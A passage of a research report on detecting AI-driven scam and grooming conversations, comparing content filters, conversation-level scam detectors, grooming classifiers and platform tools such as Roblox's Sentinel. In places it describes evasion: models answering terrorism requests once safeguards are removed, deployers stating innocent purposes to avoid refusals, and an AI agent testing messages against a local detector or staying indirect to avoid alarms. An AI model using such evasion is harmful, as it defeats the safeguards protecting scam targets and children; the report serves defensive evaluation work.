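A larger run followed in October. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), three in five of the more than 130 models tested failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This run did touch on radicalisation. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, mentions that models answered requests about it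 in detail once their safeguards were removed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them.

Even a perfect score would reveal little about how a model would behave as a first-stage agent. Some of the October prompts began by stating that the user was a terrorist, but a recruiter's system prompt would ask only for friendly conversation. A model that refuses every question about explosives could still follow that prompt. The jump from 17% to 42% also suggests that many models rely heavily on the user's stated purpose, and a careful deployer would state an innocent one.

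There seems to be no published test in which current models act as a recruiter and screen people over several turns, so nobody knows how many would refuse. A determined group could get around refusals anyway. Tech Against Terrorism warns that terrorists can strip the safeguards from an openly released model and run it offline, where no provider could monitor it.

### What three content filters flagged

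If the model does not refuse, a filter might still catch what it writes. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, which developers use to check text for harmful content. Llama Guard 3 is a language model whose categories of harm include non-violent crime. The other two mainly check for toxic and harmful speech.

For ethical reasons, the researchers could not send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues. Each lasted seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and covered only first contact and trust-building. Three human experts reviewed 40% of them. GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 dialogues each for tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. The filters scored every turn separately, and a single flagged turn flagged the whole dialogue.

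| Dialogues flagged (of 250 each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 244 (97.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| E-commerce scams | 189 (75.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Romance scams | 5 (2.0%) | 47 (18.8%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Ordinary chats | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |

Gressel and colleagues inspected the flagged romance dialogues and found that every flag was for the wrong reason. OpenAI's tool, for instance, had classed a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The researchers discarded these flags, so their abstract reports that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance dialogues.

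Gressel and colleagues also report an "FPR", but they use it to mean the share of flags that were wrong (100% minus precision) rather than the usual false positive rate. The e-commerce result confirms this, since Llama Guard's "FPR" of 2.65% is 5 of the 189 dialogues it flagged. The "FPR" of 100% for romance scams therefore doesn't mean that the filters flagged every innocent chat. The usual false positive rate, measured on the ordinary chats, was at most 1 in 250.

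OpenAI's and Google's tools were unlikely to flag the romance dialogues because they looked for abuse rather than fraud, and they missed every tax scam too. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it had a category for crimes like fraud. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which were short and so full of urgent threats that a single message could reveal the scam, but it found nothing in the romance dialogues.

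A romance scam may contain no incriminating message until the final request. A question about somebody's job is suspicious only in context, for example if the sender claims a different job than they did last week, or brings up investments soon after the target mentions savings. A filter that scores each message alone misses those connections. Making it stricter doesn't help, because it would then flag the same question from everybody.

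Scoring each turn separately also makes false alarms accumulate in long conversations. If errors are random, OpenAI's 18.8% false-alarm rate over a week of 40 turns a day, or 280 turns, corresponds to about one wrong flag in 1,300 turns. A filter can therefore be right about almost every message and still wrongly flag nearly one in five long friendships. The rate on ordinary chats might be lower only because those chats were shorter.

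Message-level detectors can improve if they have something to compare a message with. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) had a language model look up confirmed scam messages and company policies before judging a new message, and its false positive rate fell from 17.2% to 3.5%. This should work well against a ring that reuses its opening messages, but less well against an AI agent that writes a new one for each person.

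### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Safety models detect scams much better when they judge a conversation as a whole. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared four safety models, MD-Judge and three versions of Llama Guard. MD-Judge performed best and missed only 4.5% of the scams in one dataset. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was about 0.90, which suggests that roughly 15% of its flags were wrong.

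Context also helps to tell the stages of a scam apart. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, used GPT-4o to assign 152 snippets from Reddit to stages of a romance scam. Without context, it got 74.1% of the trust-building snippets right but only 28.6% of those in which the scammer first asks for money. In all 20 errors on these first requests, GPT-4o chose the next stage, in which the scammer keeps inventing emergencies to get more money, so its main difficulty was telling first requests from later ones. Many snippets were people's own accounts of a scam, and none came from an innocent chat, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

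Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, did test their system on innocent conversations. After the first three messages, the system summarises the conversation, including who the sender claims to be. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat looks high, and each time decides whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. The team tested it on two collections. ConScamBench-278, which they assembled, has 128 scams (110 real and 18 written by ChatGPT) and 150 innocent conversations. LoveFraud02 has 83 real romance frauds and no innocent conversations.

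| What the detector reads | Recall, ConScamBench-278 | False positive rate, ConScamBench-278 | Recall, LoveFraud02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Last six messages | 60.9% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Whole transcript at once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| Running summary (full system) | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

Recall rises steeply as the detector reads more of the conversation. Giving a model the entire transcript at once worked almost as well as the full system, so most of the gain seems to come from the context. The running summary takes less compute for long chats and can flag one while it is still going on.

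On LoveFraud02, the system raised its first alarm after a median of six turns, in conversations with a median length of 469 turns. That would be early enough to catch an agent while it was still screening, but a detector that flagged every stranger at the sixth turn would have done equally well on this collection. The fraudsters also posed as military officers, oil workers and celebrities, all stock characters in romance fraud, whereas a first-stage agent could use a more ordinary persona.

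On ConScamBench-278, the system missed two scams and raised four false alarms. One missed scam was a friendly exchange that never reached a request for money, a link or secrecy. The other was a wrong-number chat that ended after a brief introduction. All four false alarms were innocent wrong-number chats in which the stranger kept the conversation going. The system thus made both kinds of mistake on the sort of small talk that a first-stage agent would produce.

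Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 innocent conversations that begin the way scams do. The system flagged 5 of them, or 6.6%, including 2 of the 10 wrong-number chats. It flagged none of the messages from legitimate recruiters, though the sample was tiny. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in real use, but with so few conversations, the true rate for chats like these could be as high as 14.5%.

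Long friendships could trigger more false alarms. The innocent conversations in ConScamBench-278 had at most 32 turns, so the system checked each one only a few times. At one check every five messages, it would check a 469-message chat more than 90 times, and each check could raise a false alarm. Nobody has measured how often the system would flag two people who had been chatting innocently for a month.

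Even the measured rates would produce mostly false alarms on a platform. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 50 of them criminal, a recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 2.7% would mean 49 correct flags and about 270 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. A false positive rate of 6.6% would mean about 660 wrong flags and a precision of 7%. These figures assume that the criminal conversations get as far as most in the benchmark. In a staged recruitment funnel, most of them stop much earlier and would look more like the two scams that the system missed.

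## Grooming detectors tested on labelled chats

Researchers began building detectors for the sexual grooming of children long before AI scams became a concern, and have tested them on much larger collections of chats, each labelled as grooming or innocent. Grooming also roughly resembles staged recruitment, because the adult learns about the child and builds trust before asking for anything. The offenders in these chats were human, and no study below tries to detect receptivity screening itself. The results still give a fair idea of how often a program that reads conversations raises a false alarm.

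### Words that belong to a stage

The simplest detectors look for words typical of a particular stage of grooming. For *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012) compiled a dictionary of such words and expressions. They took the stages from Kenneth Lanning, a former FBI agent. In his account, the offender finds out about the child, wears down the child's inhibitions, isolates the child from adults who might step in, begins the abuse and may try to arrange a meeting. A list for the isolation stage might include phrases about parents being out or keeping a secret. The program counts how often a user writes something on each list.

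Other theories divide the process differently. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) summarises one by Loreen Olson and colleagues, in which a chat starts with personal information and trust-building. The predator then draws the child into a cycle of entrapment, which includes talk that makes sexual topics seem normal, isolation from other people and plans to meet. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of grooming research, lists relationship formation, emotional manipulation, boundary testing and escalation.

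All three begin with getting acquainted. Word lists work worst at this stage because the distinctive vocabulary appears later. An agent that handles only this stage, finding promising people and then handing them to a human, might never use that vocabulary.

Some detectors also measure how a person chats, including how often they start the conversation, how quickly they reply and how many questions they ask. Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2012) combined similar features with measures of the psychological categories of a person's words. Measuring chat behaviour might flag a recruiter who asks one question after another, but it would also flag a curious teenager who does the same.

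### The PAN-2012 competition

Most later research builds on a 2012 competition at PAN, a series of events on text forensics. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) describes the task and lists the final ranking. Giacomo Inches, one of the organisers, describes the data and the scoring in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Short User-Generated Documents* (2015).

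The grooming chats came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms and published their conversations with people who were later convicted. Most of the innocent chats came from Omegle, a website that paired anonymous strangers, some of whom used it for cybersex. The rest came from archives of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old system of public chat rooms, and were mainly about software. The organisers split the chats into separate conversations wherever there was a gap of more than 25 minutes, and kept only conversations of up to 150 messages. That left about 222,000 conversations. They released 30% for practice and kept the rest for the test.

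Inches wanted predators to be rare, as they are in reality. An earlier study had found that 0.25% of searches on a file-sharing network were related to child abuse, and the organisers aimed for a share about ten times higher to make the task feasible. By Vogt and colleagues' count, 2.58% of the conversations were grooming. Predators made up a much smaller share of users, with 254 among the 218,716 in the test set, or about one in 860.

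Sixteen teams submitted lists of suspected predators. The organisers ranked them by a score called F0.5, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). The general formula is

*F*β = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*).

Precision and recall count equally when β = 1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The organisers chose 0.5, which favours precision, because, as Inches explains, a police officer's time is limited and should go to the right suspects. Some participants objected that β should be at least 2, so that the program would miss fewer predators and the police would weed out the false alarms.

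| Team and official place | Users flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (1st) | 204 | 200 | 98.0% | 78.7% | 0.873 | 0.935 |
| Snider (2nd) | 186 | 183 | 98.4% | 72.0% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| Parapar and colleagues (3rd) | 181 | 170 | 93.9% | 66.9% | 0.782 | 0.869 |
| Eriksson and Karlgren (5th) | 265 | 227 | 85.7% | 89.4% | 0.875 | 0.864 |
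| Peersman and colleagues (6th) | 170 | 152 | 89.4% | 59.8% | 0.717 | 0.814 |

The winner depended on the choice of β. Eriksson and Karlgren caught 27 more predators than the winners did, but raised 34 more false alarms. With β = 1 they would have narrowly come first, and with β = 2 they would have beaten the winners by 0.89 to 0.82. A platform that bans accounts automatically would prefer the winners' detector, but one whose staff check every flag might well prefer Eriksson and Karlgren's.

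The organisers did not publish false positive rates, but the winners' rate can be calculated from the published counts. The test set had 218,716 − 254 = 218,462 innocent users, and the winners wrongly flagged 204 − 200 = 4 of them. Their false positive rate was 4 / 218,462, or 0.0018%, about one innocent user in 55,000. Even a rate this low would not guarantee good precision on a real platform. If predators were a hundred times rarer, the same detector would catch 2 predators and still wrongly flag 4 innocent users, so its precision would fall from 98% to 33%.

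The winners' method helps to explain the low rate. They first threw out every conversation that had only one participant, fewer than six messages per person or long strings of unrecognised characters. One classifier then separated suspicious conversations from ordinary ones, and a second identified which participant was the predator. Both used only the words that occurred, ignoring their order. A dataset built from the conversations that passed the initial filter is a tenth of the size of the original. If the number of innocent users shrank in the same proportion, the classifiers wrongly flagged about one in 5,500 of the people they judged. This is still very low, but many of the innocent conversations were about topics such as web standards and database software.

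The competition's second task, picking out the lines that best revealed a predator's behaviour, attracted less attention but is more informative about early-stage conversation. One expert judged all 113,888 lines that the teams submitted and considered 6,478 of them revealing. The best-scoring team returned every line written by the users it had flagged. It found 89% of the revealing lines this way, but they made up only 9% of what it returned. The winners of the first task, which was to recognise predators from whole conversations, came 13th out of 14 in the second, with one correct line among the 50 they returned.

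### Raising the alarm while the chat is going on

The PAN teams judged finished conversations, which is useful to a prosecutor but too late to protect the child. Vogt and colleagues defined a harder task, in which a detector reads a chat from the beginning and decides after each message whether to raise an alarm. The detector may not declare a chat innocent before the chat ends, because a predator could then get past it with a long, harmless opening.

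Their system has two layers. The first is a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, which they trained further on labelled chats. After each new message, it classifies a window of the latest 50 messages, or fewer if the chat has just started, as suspicious or innocent. So that one odd exchange doesn't set off an alarm, the second layer raises one only when the number of suspicious windows among the last ten reaches a threshold, which they set at five.

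To illustrate the rule on a smaller scale, suppose each window of an invented chat covers three messages and the alarm goes off when three of the last five windows are suspicious.

| After message | What has just happened | Latest window | Suspicious among last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | An adult and a child say hello in a game | Innocent | 0 |
| 3 | The adult asks how old the child is | Suspicious | 1 |
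| 4–7 | They talk about the game | Innocent | 1 |
| 8 | The adult asks whether the child's parents read these messages | Suspicious | 1 |
| 9 | The child says no | Suspicious | 2 |
| 10 | The adult asks the child to keep the chats secret | Suspicious | 3 (alarm) |
| 11 | The adult suggests another app | Suspicious | 4 |
| 12 | The child agrees | Suspicious | 5 |

The question about age raises the count of suspicious windows to one, but by message 8 that window is no longer among the last five. If one suspicious window were enough, the alarm would go off at message 3, but also when one child asked another the same question. If all five had to be suspicious, it would go off at message 12, after the child had agreed to leave the platform.

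To compare systems, Vogt and colleagues reduce the score for late alarms. If the alarm comes at message *l*, the penalty is

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−*p* × (*l* − 1))).

The penalty is 0 at the first message and approaches 1 as the chat goes on, at a rate set by the constant *p*. By convention, researchers choose *p* so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length. Here that would have been message 1,055, which Vogt and colleagues considered much too late. They chose message 90 because a typical grooming chat contains about 20 grooming messages by then. That makes *p* = ln 3 / 89, or about 0.0123. A system's speed is 1 minus its median penalty over the grooming chats it detects, and its final score is F1 multiplied by speed.

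The penalty depends only on the number of messages. In the invented chat, it is 0.06 for an alarm at message 10 and 0.07 for one at message 12, although the child agrees to move to another app in between. If an AI agent hands over to a human early, a detector with an excellent speed score could still raise the alarm too late.

To test the system, Vogt and colleagues combined 497 complete Perverted Justice chats with innocent conversations from PAN-2012 into a dataset called PANC. The medium-sized version of BERT did best overall, with a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%, and it raised its alarm after a median of 18 messages. They don't give a false positive rate, but it can be estimated from their test set, which had 1,426 grooming segments and 11,733 innocent ones (a segment is a stretch of chat of up to 150 messages). At 96% recall, the model correctly flagged about 1,370 segments. At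 82% precision, it also wrongly flagged about 300, or 2.6% of the innocent segments.

They also measured how much accuracy a detector loses by deciding early, using only the first layer and showing it a growing share of each segment.

| F1 by share of the segment read | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BERT | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Medium BERT | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
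| MobileBERT (small enough for a phone) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of the loss comes in the first fifth of the segment. The true loss from deciding early is probably larger, because a segment can come from anywhere in a chat. A segment from the third week may begin the morning after explicit talk, whereas the first tenth of everything two people write to each other is usually small talk.

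Vogt and colleagues had no complete innocent chats, so they couldn't measure how often the system would eventually raise a false alarm about two people who talk for months. As with the message filters, the chance of a false alarm would grow with the number of messages. Innocent segments average 36 messages, so 50 of them equal a chat of 1,800 messages, slightly shorter than the average grooming chat in the collection. If each segment had an independent 2.6% chance of a false alarm, the whole chat would have a 73% chance of at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain friendships, which would lower that figure, but it would still be far above 2.6%.

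MobileBERT can run on the user's own phone, where it can read messages that encryption hides from the platform. A compressed version takes up 25 megabytes and needs about two seconds for each window, but MobileBERT's precision was 69%, against 82% for the medium version. Vogt and colleagues warn that a predator with the same software could test each message in a fake parallel chat to see whether it triggers an alarm. An AI agent could do that automatically, at very little cost.

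In *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning*, Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) used federated learning to address the privacy problem. Each phone trains the detector on its own messages and sends the resulting changes in the model, but not the messages, to a central server. The researchers simulated this with 10,000 users on the PANC chats, using the same 50-message windows and alarm rule. A simple classifier made the decisions from BERT's numerical summary of each window.

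Chehbouni and colleagues state their false positive rates, which few of the older papers do. Their federated detector had a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 3%. A detector trained in the ordinary way, with all the messages in one place, had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 7%. The federated detector had fewer false positives mainly because it flagged chats less readily. When both were adjusted to a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 83% for the ordinary detector and 78% for the federated one. The researchers picked these cut-offs using the test set, so a platform that had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

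Federated learning alone doesn't stop the finished model from leaking details of the chats it was trained on. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore also tried differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into the model. When the server added noise to the combined changes, recall was 86% and the false positive rate stayed at 3%. When each phone added noise to its representation of the messages before training, recall fell to 64%.

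### Rating the degree of risk

A platform with few moderators would also want to know which chats are the most dangerous. Two papers from Purdue University describe language models trained to rate how dangerous a chat is. They use chats between offenders and real child victims, police officers posing as children, and volunteer decoys.

People first marked each short stretch of chat for twelve grooming strategies, including compliments, requests for images, secrecy and coercion. Each strategy counted as 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The risk score is the sum of these values, and it never exceeded 5 in practice. The researchers then sorted the scores into three levels called moderate, significant and severe. "Moderate" is the lowest level, so it includes even the most harmless stretches. The exact boundaries are unclear because the printed formula never gives the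 upper two levels a value above 0.4, while the cut-off for assigning a level is 0.5.

In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), Bihani and Rayz had three small language models assign a level to each stretch of four messages. The models performed similarly overall, and the table gives F1 scores for one of them, MPNet. In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025), Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz had a model related to BERT predict the score itself from stretches of three messages. The last column gives its mean squared error on severe stretches (lower is better).

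| Offender chatting with | F1, moderate | F1, significant | F1, severe | Squared error, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 6.6 |
| Real victims | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 9.1 |
| Decoys | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 7.8 |

The squared error of 9.1 for real victims means the scores were typically off by about 3 points, which is large on a scale that effectively ends at 5. On the moderate and significant levels, the squared error was between 1.2 and 1.9 for all three groups. The models were therefore least reliable at scoring the stretches in which people saw the most grooming, especially when the child was real.

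Bihani and colleagues read through the model's worst errors. Many of the severe stretches of chat that it had scored low contained no sexual or openly predatory language. The offender was manipulating the child indirectly, in sentences that would look innocent elsewhere. This finding matters most for detecting AI recruiters, but it comes from reading examples, and the researchers don't report how many errors were of this kind.

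Bihani and Rayz's second explanation is that offenders use misspellings, abbreviations and emojis, and the models handle unfamiliar words badly. Such words made up 31% of the decoy chats, where the models did worst on the middle level. The explanation fits the other two groups less well, because MPNet did better on both upper levels in police chats than in victims' chats, even though police chats contained more unfamiliar words (27% against 21%). An AI agent would not need to misspell anything and could be just as indirect as a human offender in ordinary English.

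Neither paper included innocent chats, so neither has a false positive rate. The models were small and old by current standards, and they saw only three or four messages at a time, which makes slow manipulation harder to recognise. A current large language model reading the whole conversation might do much better, as the scam detectors in the previous section did when they had more context.

### Error rates side by side

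The table lists the results with an available false positive rate. The rates for PAN-2012 and Vogt and colleagues are calculated from their published counts. In every row, the grooming chats come from decoys and the innocent ones from Omegle and IRC.

| Detector | Test data | What it judges | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-2012 winners | PAN-2012 | User | 79% | 0.002% |
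| Eriksson and Karlgren, 2012 | PAN-2012 | User | 89% | 0.02% |
| Vogt and colleagues, large BERT | PANC | Segment | 89% | 1.5% |
| Vogt and colleagues, medium BERT | PANC | Segment | 96% | 2.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues, MobileBERT | PANC | Segment | 95% | 5.2% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, ordinary training | PANC | Segment | 95% | 7% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, federated | PANC | Segment | 85% | 3% |
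| Chehbouni and colleagues, federated, stricter | PANC | Segment | 78% | 1% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, federated, noise added by server | PANC | Segment | 86% | 3% |

Detectors have not become worse since 2012, even though the rates from 2021 and 2025 are hundreds of times higher than the 2012 winners' rate. When Vogt and colleagues built PANC, they removed every segment that had fewer than six messages or was not between exactly two people. This eliminated about 86% of PAN-2012's innocent conversations, including most of the easy ones. The newer detectors also judge each segment separately, while the PAN teams could consider everything a user had written and worked under rules that rewarded caution.

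The newer rates are therefore more realistic, but they would still overwhelm a moderation team. The strict federated detector reaches 89% precision on the PANC test set because about 11% of the segments there are grooming. If 50 of 10,000 conversations were criminal, the same detector would correctly flag 39 and wrongly flag about 100, for a precision of 28%.

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the false alarms would affect some groups more than others. A grooming detector is most likely to misjudge sexual or intimate conversations, so it could lead a platform to accuse sex workers, for example. If the training chats come from convicted offenders, the detector might also learn to associate the dialect of an over-policed group with grooming.

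Little new research with measured error rates is being published. An and colleagues searched for grooming studies published between October 2024 and the start of December 2025, and only five computational ones met their criteria.

### Recognising grooming or recognising the website

The main objection to nearly all these results is that the grooming chats come from one website and the innocent chats from others, so a detector can score well by learning to tell the websites apart. Such a detector would be of little use on a platform that offenders share with everyone else.

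A program has plenty of opportunity to tell the PAN-2012 chats apart by source rather than by signs of grooming. Among the most frequent words in one of the IRC archives are "bugzilla" and "html5", which a predator is unlikely to use with a child. Even without the words, a program could use the number of conversations each user appears in. The published counts imply that every Omegle user in the test set appears in exactly one conversation, while the average user from the decoy chats appears in about 16. Teams that merged everything a user had written into one profile could have benefited from this without noticing, since the decoy chats would produce much longer profiles.

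The decoys also wrote differently from children. They wanted convictions, so they often tried to get the offender to be sexually explicit and arrange a meeting. Linguists who compared the chats with real cases found that the decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that some real victims experience. Their language is also dated, and they contain no emojis. Perverted Justice stopped its decoy operations in 2019.

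Vogt and colleagues' best system raised its alarm after a median of 18 messages, although a typical chat takes about 90 messages to accumulate 20 that count as grooming. The system may have detected subtle early signs of grooming, but it may also have responded to the way people wrote in the chat rooms where the volunteers worked.

The organisers of PAN-2012 included chats from Omegle, where some users were having cybersex, so that a detector couldn't succeed merely by flagging sexual language. But Omegle users were strangers who would probably never meet again, so the innocent chats contain hardly any couples, relatives or old friends. Vogt and colleagues print two excerpts that their system flagged as grooming, and say that both could just as well come from a chat between lovers. They call this a feature that separates the two classes in their data "but not in reality".

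A second defence is that researchers have had little choice. Inches found the police reluctant to share chats with real victims. Vogt and colleagues note that in Germany it is illegal, except in a criminal investigation, to obtain chat logs with sexual content involving children. In 2015, Yun-Gyung Cheong and colleagues studied real grooming chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, but the data are not public. Chehbouni and colleagues hope that federated learning will let detectors learn from chats that users report, though they admit that groomed children often trust the offender and may not report anything. Companies that run platforms are better placed because they have their own users' messages, which Roblox, for instance, can use to develop its Sentinel detector. These obstacles explain why the data are poor, but they don't make the error rates more trustworthy, and Vogt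 and colleagues say that their models are not ready for real use.

The Purdue papers come closer to an answer because they include real victims' chats. MPNet's overall F1 was 0.68 on victims' chats and 0.60 on decoys' chats, so small language models can learn from real cases at least as well as from staged ones. But the researchers trained and tested a separate model for each group. They did not train a model on decoys' chats and then test it on victims' chats, as a platform relying on the public data would be doing.

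A convincing test would take its grooming chats and its innocent chats from the same source. Perverted Justice's volunteers presumably also talked to adults who left as soon as they heard the child's supposed age, and those conversations would have been ideal innocent examples. Neither PAN-2012 nor the two studies that used PANC included such conversations.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to treat the rates in the table as a best case. Ordinary chats between friends and couples would probably trigger more false alarms than the Omegle and IRC chats did, and offenders who take their time would be harder to catch than those a decoy urged on. A first-stage agent would be harder still to catch, because its chats might end before the explicit requests that are common in the decoy chats.

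## Grooming detectors on live platforms and their false alarms

Platform companies can develop grooming detectors on their users' messages instead of decoy chats, and their moderators can check which alarms were right. Several have described how their detectors work, but they publish much less about errors than academics do. Some of the few available error figures come from reports that the European Union requires from companies that scan private messages for child abuse.

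### How Roblox scores its users

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has run a detector called Sentinel since late 2024. It has described Sentinel in unusual detail and released it as open-source software. In 2025, more than 111 million people used Roblox each day, sending an average of 6.1 billion chat messages daily.

Roblox's Sentinel captures text chat in one-minute snapshots. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together, and compares it with two indexes of example messages. The safe index comes from users with long, clean records on Roblox. The harmful index has 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. According to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids*, a message's score is its similarity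 to the harmful examples divided by its similarity to the safe ones. Sentinel ignores messages that don't resemble either.

In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the safe index, but "Where are you from?" matches the harmful one. Sentinel does not flag a user for one such question, though it may start to gather more information about them. Scam workers ask the same question in their first conversations, so Sentinel can detect a signal at the stage where word lists work worst. The question is probably a stronger signal in a children's game than on a dating app, where nearly everyone asks it.

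Offenders often hide a few bad messages among many harmless ones, which would keep their average score low. Sentinel therefore measures the skewness of a user's scores over time, which is high when most scores are low and a few are much higher. The standard formula averages the cubes of the scores' distances from the mean, then divides the result by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing gives the rare large distances most of the weight. The scores below are invented.

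| User | Scores | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 messages at 0.1, 5 at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Bob | 9 messages at 0.1, 1 at 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
| Carl | 90 messages at 0.1, 10 at 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
| Dan | 1 message at 0.1, 9 at 0.6 | 0.55 | −2.67 |

Ann and Bob have the same average, but only Bob has an outlier. Carl has sent ten times as many suspicious messages as Bob, but only because he chats ten times as much, so his skewness is the same. Roblox uses skewness so that Sentinel doesn't flag people for being talkative.

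A test based on skewness alone would miss Dan, because suspicious messages are normal for him. Roblox also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful index overall, which should catch him. An AI agent that asked strangers the same personal questions all day would look more like Dan than like Bob.

When Sentinel flags a user, trained analysts, typically former FBI or CIA agents and other experts, review the case. Their decisions help update the indexes, so Sentinel learns mostly from offenders Roblox has already caught. If a first-stage agent moved people to another app before it broke any rule, moderators would have no clear violation to add to the harmful index.

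In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach, and says it caught many of them before anyone could file a complaint. The 35% is a share of detected cases. Recall can't be calculated because nobody can count the offenders Roblox missed.

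Roblox's announcement gives neither a false positive rate nor the number of flags that analysts dismissed. InfoQ describes Sentinel as favouring recall over precision, so analysts probably dismiss many of them. The 1,200 reports could have come from 2,000 flags or from 200,000, and the difference would matter to the people whose chats the analysts read.

### Tools from Thorn and Microsoft

Smaller platforms can buy or borrow a detector. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, builds one with the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies. According to Thorn's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023), a language model first learns the patterns of grooming. Classifiers then label each message, for example as a question about age or an attempt to arrange a meeting, and give the whole conversation a risk score.

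In Thorn's example, one user asks another about a girl the second user chats with. The tool scores the question about her age 98.5% for the age label and the reply that she is in New York 98.9% for personal information. The whole conversation scores 90%. The question about where she lives has no label, although a screener's questions would be the main evidence when the other person hardly answers.

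Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) announced a separate "grooming" label, with a confidence score for each message. Thorn intends the label to cover the early stages of grooming too, but the training messages it lists are about sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), abuse images, minors' own sexual images and offline child abuse. None of these subjects would come up in a friendly screening conversation.

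Neither announcement gives error rates. Thorn's own survey suggests why they matter. In it, 32% of young people counted friends they had made online among their closest, so a detector that treated every warm conversation between people who had met online as suspicious would flag many ordinary conversations between friends.

Microsoft's tool, Project Artemis, is older and simpler. Microsoft's pre-launch outline describes text-matching rules that turn a conversation into a series of ones and zeros showing which rules it matches. Algorithms then estimate the risk and the participants' possible ages. Microsoft tested Artemis on Xbox chats and launched it in January 2020, with human moderators reviewing the flags. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that Microsoft's digital safety chief called the tool "by no means a panacea".

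*Presentation of Findings LIBE Shadows Meeting* (2021), prepared for negotiators from the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, rated Artemis as state of the art but neither "sufficiently reliable" nor the least intrusive method. It listed the reliability of Facebook's grooming detector as unknown. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), found that grooming detection technology was substantially less accurate than technology for detecting known abuse images.

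The debate in Europe has often focused on a single accuracy figure. In *Leak on chat control*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of scanning, describes a leaked record in which the European Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for grooming to be innocent. This forecast amounts to a precision of 90%, but the number of innocent conversations flagged also depends on the total number of flags.

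### The figures companies report to the EU

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error figures from five companies for 2023 and 2024. Of these, only Yubo, a French social app, reported detecting grooming.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of automatic matches with known abuse images that human reviewers rejected |
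| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Share of items acted on that Meta later restored |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of automatic grooming flags on which moderators took no action |

None of these is a false positive rate in the usual sense. Google and Yubo give the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100% minus precision. Meta counts only mistakes it later reversed, so its figure would leave out wrong decisions that users never challenged.

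Yubo reports the 13% as an "accuracy" of 87%. The Commission explains that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags as grooming, so this figure is also precision. It is close to the 90% in the leaked forecast, while the 2023 figure implied twice the forecast's 10% share of false alarms.

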